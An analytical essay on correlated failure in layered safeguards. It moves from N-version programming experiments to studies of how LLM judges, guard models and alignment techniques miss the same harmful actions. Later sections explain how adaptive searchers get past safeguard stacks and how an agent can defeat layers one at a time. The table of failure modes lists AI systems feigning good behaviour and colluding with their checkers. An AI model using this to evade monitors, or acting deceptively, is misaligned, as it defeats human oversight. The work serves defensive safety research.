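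This can happen even if the teams did not copy each other, because a plan that gets past one layer is more likely to be a hard one. In the example, only a tenth of harmful plans are hard, but 91 per cent of the plans that get past one layer are hard, and the next layer is likely to miss those too. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that do not affect each other. Each lands tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26 per cent of the time instead of 25.

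Small differences in how difficult inputs are can matter a great deal when the reliability target is high. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than a tenth of the possible programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but it takes 17 programs because some inputs are harder than others.

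These results are averages over the layers that designers might have built, and a particular pair may have no gaps in common. The company therefore can't use the formula to calculate the joint gap of its own stack. The formula does show that separate development is no reason to expect the product rule to hold.

### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams work in the same way, so a plan that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each plan, and for methods A and B

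P(both miss) = m_A × m_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if plans that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two layers together miss fewer plans than the product rule predicts.

Suppose the two layers' hard tenths in the earlier example don't overlap. Both layers then miss 0.91 × 0.01 of the plans in each hard tenth and 0.01² of the plans in the remaining eight-tenths. The total is 0.19 per cent of all plans, about a fifth of what the product rule predicts. If half of each hard tenth overlaps with the other, the joint miss rate is 4.2 per cent. The product rule is exactly right when a tenth of each overlaps, the amount expected by chance.

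A layer can therefore be valuable even if it looks poor on its own. For example, a layer that misses 95 per cent of the ordinary plans but only 1 per cent of the hard tenth would miss 86 per cent of plans overall. Pairing it with the original layer would bring the joint miss rate down to 0.95 per cent, whereas adding a second layer of the original kind, which misses only 10 per cent on its own, would leave the joint rate at 8.3 per cent. Littlewood and colleagues note the same possibility for software, where a pair built by two inferior but very different methods may beat a pair built by the two best ones.

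They doubt, though, that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller had calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs and found it positive in one and negative in the other, but the negative case was rather contrived. It is still reasonable to expect a mixed pair of methods to do better than the original model predicts, if the individual miss rates stay the same, because two methods never have identical weaknesses.

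### Twenty-seven programs

In the best-known test of independence, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students write the same program from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). The program had to read simulated radar reflections, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

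The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. That count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected figure, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

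The distance between the programmers made no evident difference to whether their programs failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those too. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the failures were independent, we would expect the two programs to share fewer than one.

Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for these mistakes. When they asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar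 answers.

Redundancy still helped: Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a vote among three, a reduction by a factor of about 17. Based on the individual failure counts, three programs that failed independently would have had a rate of about 0.000001, several hundred times lower than a single program's.

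The reply was to Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming as a disciplined method. In their view, the problem was too small to allow much diversity, the programs had been tested too little, and a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with programs in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

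Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The published UCLA papers contained no test of whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Knight and Leveson's students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and the resulting failure rates were lower than any the UCLA group had published. Knight and Leveson conceded that the inputs in one UCLA experiment, which had an average failure rate of 0.27, may have been chosen for their difficulty.

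A later experiment provided stronger evidence than either side's arguments. A group led by David Eckhardt at NASA, which included one of the critics, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and published the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the group reached the same conclusion they had. The critics may still have been right that a better process would produce fewer shared failures, but nobody had shown this in a controlled comparison.

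Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that programs fail independently for one small problem, solved mostly by people with little professional experience. They said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that redundancy was useless. Their experiment is good evidence against assuming that programs fail independently because their programmers worked apart, though it offers little evidence of how much dependence to expect in another field.

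The question has become practical again because programs are now cheap to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions used to cost about N times as much as one, and that people have started experimenting with many versions now that language models can write them. A company could also ask a language model for 20 more prohibitions in an afternoon, but if one model drafts them all, they will not even have separate authors.

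### Common causes and the floor they set

Reliability engineers often deal with shared failures more crudely. Their beta factor, β, is the probability that when one component fails, the others fail too from the same cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

The beta factor divides a layer's miss rate into a common part, βm, which gets past every layer, and a separate part, (1 − β)m, which follows the product rule. For k similar layers, this gives roughly

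G ≈ βm + ((1 − β)m)ᵏ

As k grows, the last term shrinks towards zero but βm stays the same, so βm is a floor that further layers can't lower.

Littlewood cites earlier work on hardware in which the data put the beta factor between 0.07 and 0.4. If the company's five layers each had a miss rate of 0.1 and a beta factor in this range, between 0.7 and 4 per cent of harmful plans would pass all five, compared with 0.001 per cent if the layers failed independently. The hardware data were scanty and are not direct evidence about prohibitions, but they suggest that a modest amount of common failure is normal even among physical components, for which independence had seemed most plausible.

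Littlewood also doubted that β stays the same when components improve. Suppose the company halves each layer's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.05 by fixing gaps that only one layer has. If β was 0.07, the part of the miss rate common to all layers was 0.007, and the repairs don't change it. β therefore doubles to 0.14, and the stack's miss rate still can't fall below 0.007, although each layer does better when tested alone.

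### A shared blind spot under search

The floor matters far more for a searcher than for accidents. Let c be the share of harmful plans that lie in a shared blind spot, meaning that all layers miss them for a common reason however many layers the company adds. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these are the plans with a difficulty of 1. Assume that the layers miss all other plans independently, each with miss rate m. A harmful plan then passes if it lies in the blind spot, which has probability c, or if it lies outside and every layer happens to miss it, which has probability (1 − c)mᵏ. Together,

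G = c + (1 − c)mᵏ

If c = 0.0001 and m = 0.1, about 110 of a million harmful plans drawn at random pass five layers, and 100 of those lie in the blind spot. The total falls to 100 with eight layers and stays there even with a thousand layers. The table shows the chance that at least one plan passes 11 layers, with and without the blind spot.

| Plans compared | No shared blind spot | Blind spot of 1 in 10,000 |
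|---|---|---|
| 1 (an accident) | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | almost certain |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 | almost certain |

Each added layer now multiplies the searcher's work by ten only until mᵏ is about as small as c, which here happens at the fourth layer. Further layers mostly stop plans the searcher doesn't need. To hold the searcher's chance of success to 1 per cent over a million plans, the company has to bring c below about one in 100 million, and adding layers doesn't lower c.

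The figure of 0.0001 is favorable to the company. With a miss rate of about 0.1, it implies a beta factor of 0.001, and the lowest value in the hardware data is 70 times as high. Once a searcher finds one plan in the blind spot, similar plans are also likely to pass.

Accidents rarely reveal a blind spot in the prohibitions. If the company has 1,000 harmful accidents a year and the prohibitions miss one in 10,000, one gets through every ten years on average. The company could reasonably consider this excellent performance and still have no protection against an agent that compares a million plans.

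Testing can in principle detect a blind spot, but it can take a great many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 46,000 failure-free trials to be 99 per cent confident that a failure rate is no worse than one in 10,000. For one in 100 million, the figure is about 460 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence for software that must be extremely reliable. The company's tests also have to resemble the plans a searcher would consider, and it can't easily draw a fair sample of plans that nobody there has imagined.

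### How rule-writers come to share a blind spot

People who write prohibitions usually start from a list of past incidents. If every leak on the company's list went out by email or web upload, everyone who reads it will think of those routes first. They also share a vocabulary, so they may all ban "sending" records and not notice that an agent could put the records in a calendar meeting that an outsider can open. Both the list and the vocabulary reflect the same picture of how the harm happens, in which somebody takes a file from inside the company and passes it to someone outside.

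Designers can miss the same plans without talking to one another. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, discuss organisations whose staff went to similar schools and use similar reference books, and so may have the same "mental blind spots". They treat such a blind spot as a set of inputs with high difficulty. Even completely isolated teams can fail together on those inputs, because their similar education came before the isolation.

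The people who test the rules may have the same background as the people who wrote them. Knight and Leveson describe a study by Leveson and Timothy Shimeall in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that if programmers tend to make certain mistakes, the people who construct the test data may too. A tester who has read the company's list of incidents will probably try email and uploads.

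The problem could be worse for rules than for programs, because the students had a specification that determined the correct answer for every input, whereas someone writing a prohibition has to imagine the harmful plans as well as forbid them. A company can, however, amend its rules after each incident, which closes known gaps but also gives every rule-writer the same incident to think of.

*Gregory v. Helvering*, a tax case the United States Supreme Court decided in 1935, allows a partial test of the idea. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another firm, and she wanted to sell the shares and keep the money. If her company had handed them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, in September 1928, she created a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, and dissolved the new company within days. She received the shares, which were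 its only assets, and sold them.

Each step fitted a provision of the tax statute. The law let shareholders receive stock without immediate tax as part of a "reorganization", which it defined to include a transfer of assets to a company that the same shareholder controlled. It taxed the proceeds of a dissolved company as a capital gain, less heavily than a dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals accepted the arrangement, but an appeals court and then the Supreme Court rejected it. They held that a reorganization meant rearranging a business, and that the new company had never had one.

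The case shows that a searcher with good advice can find a plan that complies with the wording of several provisions at once. It also fits the idea of a shared picture, since the drafters seem to have assumed that anyone who sets up a company intends to use it. But the provisions weren't separate bans on a single harm, and one success doesn't prove that their gaps were related. An adviser who compares enough schemes will eventually find one that passes even if the gaps are unrelated, and the court record doesn't show how many schemes Gregory's advisers considered and dropped. The courts finally stopped the plan by interpreting the law according to its purpose, which is a different kind of safeguard from another detailed rule.

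### Forcing authors to differ

If similar authors produce similar gaps, a company can make them work differently, which engineers call forced diversity. A software manager, for instance, may require different programming languages or test methods. For rules, a company might have one author restrict what data the agent can read and another restrict whom it can contact. Or it might give one author the list of incidents and ask another, who hasn't seen it, to think of ways to steal the records.

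Salako and Strigini worked out when such measures can be expected to help. Their model includes influences that affect both teams, such as shared tests or a clarification sent to everyone. They proved that, for two teams that work in the same way, replacing a shared influence with two separate ones of the same kind never increases the expected rate of joint failure if nothing else changes.

Suppose two authors each write a rule from a list of incidents, and half of all such lists mention calendar invitations. An author whose list mentions them writes a rule that misses 10 per cent of plans that use them, and an author whose list doesn't writes one that misses 90 per cent. Averaged over the lists, each rule misses half of these plans. If both authors use the same list, the chance that both rules miss such a plan is the average of 0.1² and 0.9², or 41 per cent. If each has a separate list,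 chosen independently, the chance falls to 0.5², or 25 per cent, although each rule still misses half of the plans on average.

Salako and Strigini also extended an earlier result by Littlewood and Miller to teams with common influences. If two layers built by method A would work as well together as two built by method B, a mixed pair is on average at least as good as either. For longer stacks, Littlewood and colleagues report that spreading the layers as evenly as possible over the available methods is best, other things being equal. With five layers and three methods, using two layers from A, two from B and one from C is better than using three from A and one from each of the others.

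The proofs support diversity only when the company gives up nothing else to get it. Isolated teams, for example, can't warn each other about mistakes. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing considered an important defence against requirements errors. Airbus did use diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Salako and Strigini object to treating this as a choice between complete isolation and no diversity at all. If someone finds the calendar gap, telling every author will probably do more good than harm, even though they will then think more alike. Likewise, dropping a common test to keep the teams apart may make every layer worse.

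To choose methods with different weaknesses, the company must also know those weaknesses. Littlewood and colleagues point out that managers seldom do, and that they usually know more about which mistakes people make than about how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. Two people may write prohibitions using different software and formats and still both picture a leak as a file in an outgoing message. Forced diversity can't help with a plan that every available method misses, because the plan's difficulty stays at 1 however many of those methods the company uses.

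The theorems also rank ways of working by their average results, without giving the size of the gain. A company that requires its designers to work differently improves its chances, but it has to test its own layers together to learn how often they miss the same plans.

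## How often safeguards for AI systems fail together

Few people have measured how often several AI safeguards fail together on the same harmful plans. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for layers that check each action an AI agent proposes before it is carried out, and found only one earlier study of how failures coincide within a stack of AI safeguards.

### Written rules and model judges

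The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, mostly computer commands and code. According to their labels, a safeguard should block 560, allow 379 and warn about the other 180. The actions to block include commands that destroy data or expose passwords.

One layer was a set of 174 written rules, each matching a pattern in the text of the action. The other four were language models acting as judges: three versions of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person for review.

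The rules missed 13.4 per cent of the 560 actions they should have blocked, and Opus missed 10.5 per cent. If they missed independently, about 1.4 per cent would get past both. In fact 1.3 per cent did, or seven actions. Haiku also missed 10.5 per cent, so if Haiku and Opus missed independently, 1.1 per cent would get past both models. In fact 5.2 per cent did, or 29 actions.

A common measure of such overlap is the correlation φ (phi), which is 0 if two layers miss independently and 1 if they always miss the same plans. For layers with miss rates m₁ and m₂,

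P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

For Haiku and Opus this gives 0.052 = 0.011 + φ × 0.094, so the correlation φ is about 0.43. All six pairs of judges had a correlation clearly above zero, but Yang detected none in the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge. Actions that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for another, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, but different actions are hard for the rules.

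### What an extra layer is worth

Yang expresses these results in "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would miss as many actions as the real stack does. Each of these imaginary layers has the typical miss rate of the real ones, g, which is their geometric mean. For two layers, that is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The number n then satisfies gⁿ = G, so

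n = log G ÷ log g

For Haiku and Opus, log 0.052 ÷ log 0.105 is 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. Two equally good layers that miss exactly the same plans would score 1. If their miss rates differ, the lowest possible score is somewhat above 1, because the better layer alone misses fewer plans than the typical one.

The scores also depend on whether an action that a layer refers to a person counts as caught. The figures above count it as caught. A stricter count treats it as missed, since a company may have nobody to review it. On the stricter count, two judges are worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge are worth about 1.9 to 2.1. The table shows the stricter results for several stacks, next to the product of the layers' separate miss rates.

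| Stack | Share that passed every layer | Product rule | Worth in independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.1 |
| Haiku and Opus | 6.3% | 1.5% | 1.3 |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 5.7% | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| All four judges | 3.4% | 0.03% | 1.65 |
| Rules and all four judges | 0.4% | 0.004% | 2.8 |

The last stack is similar to the company's five bans, because it has five layers that each miss between a tenth and a fifth of harmful plans. By the product rule, one harmful action in 26,000 would pass all five. Two of the 560 did, or one in 280. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but even the lowest rate in Yang's 95 per cent interval is about one in 2,300, eleven times the predicted rate.

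To see what each layer adds, Yang took each trio of judges and counted how many of the actions it missed would be caught by the rules or by the fourth judge. Across the four trios, the rules caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22, or 31 and 21 if referrals count as catches. Much of the drop comes from GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person. Its miss rate for harmful actions is 1.4 per cent if somebody handles its referrals and 9.8 per cent if nobody does. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions, so a company needs to know who will read the referrals before it can say how useful such a judge is.

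A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the miss rate of the written rules from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but they stopped nothing that any trio of judges had missed. A company that tested only its rules would have recorded a fifth fewer misses, even though its stack was no safer. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 per cent of harmful actions on its own, but it caught nine that the trios had missed.

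Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairs of Claude models were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers on the stricter count, and pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude model were worth 1.34 to 1.44. But the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the exact model version or settings, which may explain the difference. Yang therefore added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and kept full records. Its pairs with the other four judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34, which is no real advantage.

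Ghanem (2026) offers a likely explanation in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Vendors train their models with different procedures, but typically on much of the same public text.

### Limits of the rules' advantage

Yang did not establish that rules and judges miss independently. That would have required ruling out that a miss by one layer more than doubles, or more than halves, the odds of a miss by the other. None of the four pairs passed this test, and three could not have passed even if the layers had been perfectly independent, because their samples were too small.

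The test set also favoured the rules. The same project produced the rules and all the test actions, and its developers had used 300 of those actions to tune the rules. On 189 actions from areas the rules did not target, such as cloud credentials and network settings, they missed 52.9 per cent of what they should have blocked, compared with about 6 per cent on the rest. In such areas, the rules would let through about half of what a judge misses, even if their failures were fully independent of the judge's.

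The advantage shrank further on 558 risky commands that another research team had collected. Each layer alone missed 60 to 77 per cent of them. On Yang's scale, 0 means that two layers' misses overlap as much as possible and 1 means that the layers miss independently. The rules paired with a judge had scored 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions, but scored 0.43 to 0.49 on these commands. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Much of the overlap between the rules and the judges came from commands that were hard for all the layers.

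It is less clear why the judges miss the same actions. On the original actions, difficulty explained between 32 and 62 per cent of their excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted referrals. The rest may come from something the judges have in common or from difficulty that the measure did not capture.

All of these results concern random failure, because nobody rewrote the actions after learning what the layers blocked. Yang warns that a company facing an attacker who adapts can't rely on a score near 2. Even a searcher that drew at random from the same harmful actions and could check each one would need only about 80 draws, on average, to find one that passes both the rules and Opus. A searcher that knows the rules can choose actions that match none of them, so only the judge could block those actions.

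### Errors that language models share

Language models also often make the same mistakes on tasks other than judging actions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong answers per question, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong answers per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

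Models from the same company agreed more often, but some from different companies were almost interchangeable. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A company that bought these two models as separate layers would have had little reason to suspect that they were so similar.

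Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every employer uses a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 employers' rankings were independent, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation, about 20 per cent got none. The same calculation applies to a stack of safeguards, where a plan that every layer misses corresponds to an applicant whom every employer rejects.

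More accurate models had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for the company that made them and, where they knew it, the underlying design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models agree often just because both are right. For example, if two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. To correct for this, Goel and colleagues worked out

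(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty did not seem to explain much of the trend.

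Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier. Overlap remains substantial among Yang's newer judges, which check agents' actions, but five judges are too few to show whether the overlap is still growing with capability.

If correlation does rise with capability, a stack of better judges may still let less through. Suppose two judges each miss 10 per cent of harmful plans, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula for φ, both miss 3.7 per cent of the plans. If newer versions each miss 5 per cent, with a correlation of 0.5, both miss 2.6 per cent. The newer stack is safer, but multiplying its judges' miss rates understates how often both miss by a factor of about ten, compared with about four for the older stack.

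*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much a panel gains from additional members. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, 51 in all, although independence would predict fewer than one such item.

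Results for votes do not carry over directly to stacks, where one objection is enough to stop a plan. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so all 15 failed together on only 1.6 per cent. A stack can benefit when one model is right and most are wrong, which a majority vote can't, but it also raises more false alarms. The benefit is still much smaller than it would be if the models erred independently. In that case, even if each model got half the questions wrong, all 15 would fail together on only 0.003 per cent.

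Safeguards with different purposes can also work in much the same way. Goel and colleagues mention "unlearning", a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed it as a complement to training a model to refuse harmful requests, but later work found that it functions much like refusal training. A company that lists the two as separate layers may be counting one layer twice.

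These studies of shared errors all used fixed questions, so they too concern random failure.

### Three questions about safeguards under search

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model that anyone can download, with weak safety training. The safeguards included a guard model that classifies requests and answers, two detectors that read the main model's internal activity, and an added instruction to refuse harmful requests. For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated searcher looked for a wording that would make the model comply, adapting to the safeguard it faced. They then repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, which is also an older model but refuses more readily.

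Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people easily confuse three questions:

- Can a searcher reach the same harms past each safeguard, if it may choose a new wording each time?
- Do two safeguards fail on the same input?
- What gets past the assembled stack?

Suppose the company tests its mail filter and its second AI model separately, and a searcher gets the customer list past each one with a different message. Each layer might have stopped the message that got past the other, so the separate tests don't show how well the two work together. When both are in place, the searcher needs a single message that passes both, which may be harder to find. But one layer may also make the next less effective by changing what it receives.

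For the first question, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded, for each safeguard, which of the 100 requests the search got past it. With no safeguard, the search succeeded on 74 per cent of requests. The guard model reduced this to 3 per cent, but with any of the other six safeguards the success rate was still between 65 and 75 per cent. The correlations between pairs of these six ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

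But the search also gave similar results from run to run with no safeguard in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against the unprotected model, and the correlation between two runs averaged 0.62. The three estimates behind that average ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, and no pair of safeguards exceeded the average by more than 0.026. The safeguards were not independent, but the experiment gives no reason to think that any two of them overlap because of how they work. The search may have succeeded on the same requests each time.

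Much of the overlap arose because Vicuna complied with some requests far more readily than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the search had succeeded on each request with no safeguard, 71 per cent of the average correlation among the six safeguards disappeared. A statistical model that gave each request its own level of difficulty accounted for 83 per cent. On Llama 2, the first adjustment removed only 34 per cent, so the share depends on which model the safeguards protect.

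Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts. The failures of two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 on Vicuna because neither safeguard blocked or altered any prompt, so the correlation was not evidence of shared blind spots. Four of the seven safeguards returned the model's own answer to nearly every prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison to expose safeguards that do nothing.

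A layer that blocks many prompts may still add little protection. On Llama 2, one of the detectors blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64 per cent), but nearly all of these would have failed anyway. A company that used this block rate to measure protection would badly overestimate the detector.

### What the assembled stack let through and refused

For the third question, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search against the full stack and compared its success with an estimate from the single-layer tests. The estimate counted a request as getting through if the search had got it past every layer separately. It does not assume that the layers fail independently, because it uses the actual overlap between the requests that got past each one.

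| Stack | Estimate from single layers | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, six layers without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2, six layers without the guard model | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

The estimate for the six-layer stack on Vicuna was ten percentage points too low. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given a much worse estimate, about 14 per cent. Adding the other five layers to the best one reduced the searcher's success by only seven or eight percentage points, and on Llama 2 the six together did no better than the best one alone. With all seven layers on Vicuna, so few requests got through that the differences mean little. Four pairs of safeguards were also tested, and each pair let through at least as much as its better member did alone.

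The guard model provided most of the full stack's protection, but its effectiveness depended on the searcher. A second search procedure examined only about a thirtieth as many candidates and did worse against the other six safeguards, yet it got past the guard model on 19 per cent of requests, compared with 3 per cent for the first. A company that had tested only against the first searcher would have thought the guard model was a nearly complete defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that such a measurement applies to a particular combination of stack, searcher and protected model, and that an estimate calculated from the results for single layers is a best case.

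The single-layer tests also understated how many harmless requests the stack would refuse. Without safeguards, Vicuna refused eight of 100 such requests. With one safeguard at a time, it answered between 61 and 92, and 60 requests were refused in at least one of the seven tests. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that were not refused in any single-layer test. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives or how it produces its answer, and combining them with other layers caused refusals that no layer had caused alone.

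The single-layer tests suggested that the stack would refuse 90 per cent of another 400 harmless requests, but it refused 398. A stack that refuses this many harmless requests is of no use to a company, however few harmful ones get through. On Llama 2, the stack refused every harmless request in both sets, but that model had already refused half of the first set and 88 per cent of the second with no safeguards.

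This experiment concerns search, unlike the studies with fixed questions. Its numbers may not apply to current commercial systems, because it covers two small older models, single exchanges and one set of harmful requests. The method also reveals least about the strongest layers, because a layer that blocks nearly everything has too few failures to show whether they coincide with another layer's. Other researchers have also defeated layered safeguards with adaptive methods, so this stack isn't the only one vulnerable to search.

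### Conditions that would defeat several techniques

Most of these safeguards check what a model receives or does. Dung and Mai instead examine techniques meant to make the AI system itself safe. They chose seven techniques and seven "failure modes", conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

Three of the techniques train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model rates them according to written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system. Two more techniques give a person a larger role in judging or dividing up difficult work. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems,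 and developers train a stronger system on the result.

The last two are less alike. Representation engineering finds and alters the activity inside a model that is associated with a concept such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The table lists the techniques that Dung and Mai's chart marks as vulnerable to each condition.

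| Condition | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of a safer system | iterated amplification, Scientist AI | debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Systems start to feign good behaviour early in training | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
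| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour in general | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations | all except Scientist AI | |

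The three feedback techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share nearly all their failure modes. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six, and human feedback has five of those. Combining all three therefore gives a developer little more protection against these failure modes than using one. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only failure mode Dung and Mai list for both is that good behaviour fails to carry over. They therefore recommend more research on combining these two techniques, though they note that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

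Dung and Mai filled in the chart by argument, not experiment, and call their analysis exploratory and uncertain. Some entries are debatable even by their own account. For instance, the chart lists iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, while their discussion says it may be prone to both. The marks also don't give probabilities, so two techniques with the same marks could still fail on different occasions, and one shared condition could matter more than five others combined.

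The conditions also include both random failure and search. Gaps in the safeguards would not cause a sudden jump in capabilities, so a developer can treat such a jump much like an accident. A system that feigns good behaviour, or colludes with the system meant to check it, may be looking for those gaps. The chart gives both the same kind of mark, although a gap that rarely matters when capabilities jump could be the one such a system is searching for.

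## When layers can be defeated one at a time

A thief opening a lock with five dials numbered 0 to 9 may have to try all 100,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at the right digit, he needs at most 50 tries, because he can confirm each digit while the others are still wrong.

Stacks of safeguards can also differ in whether an agent can defeat their layers one at a time. Suppose the company's five layers miss harmful plans independently, each with a miss rate of 0.1. An agent that hears only "refused" has to keep drawing whole plans, and since one in 100,000 passes, it needs 100,000 tries on average. If it can find a way past each layer separately, it needs an average of ten tries per layer, or 50 in all. With k layers that each have a miss rate of m, the average number of tries is (1/m)ᵏ when the agent draws whole plans and k/m when it can work on one layer at a time.

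| Layers | Tries with whole plans | Tries with one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 8 | 100 million | 80 |
| 11 | 100 billion | 110 |

Each new layer multiplies the agent's expected number of tries by ten if it has to test whole plans, but adds only ten tries if it can defeat the layers one at a time. The best argument for stacking layers against a searcher was that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries, which depends on the tries multiplying. To make an agent try a million times on average, the company needs six layers if the tries multiply and 100,000 if they add.

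### What makes the costs add

The agent can work on the layers one at a time if it can find out how one part of a plan fares, and if changing that part doesn't affect how the plan fares against the other layers.

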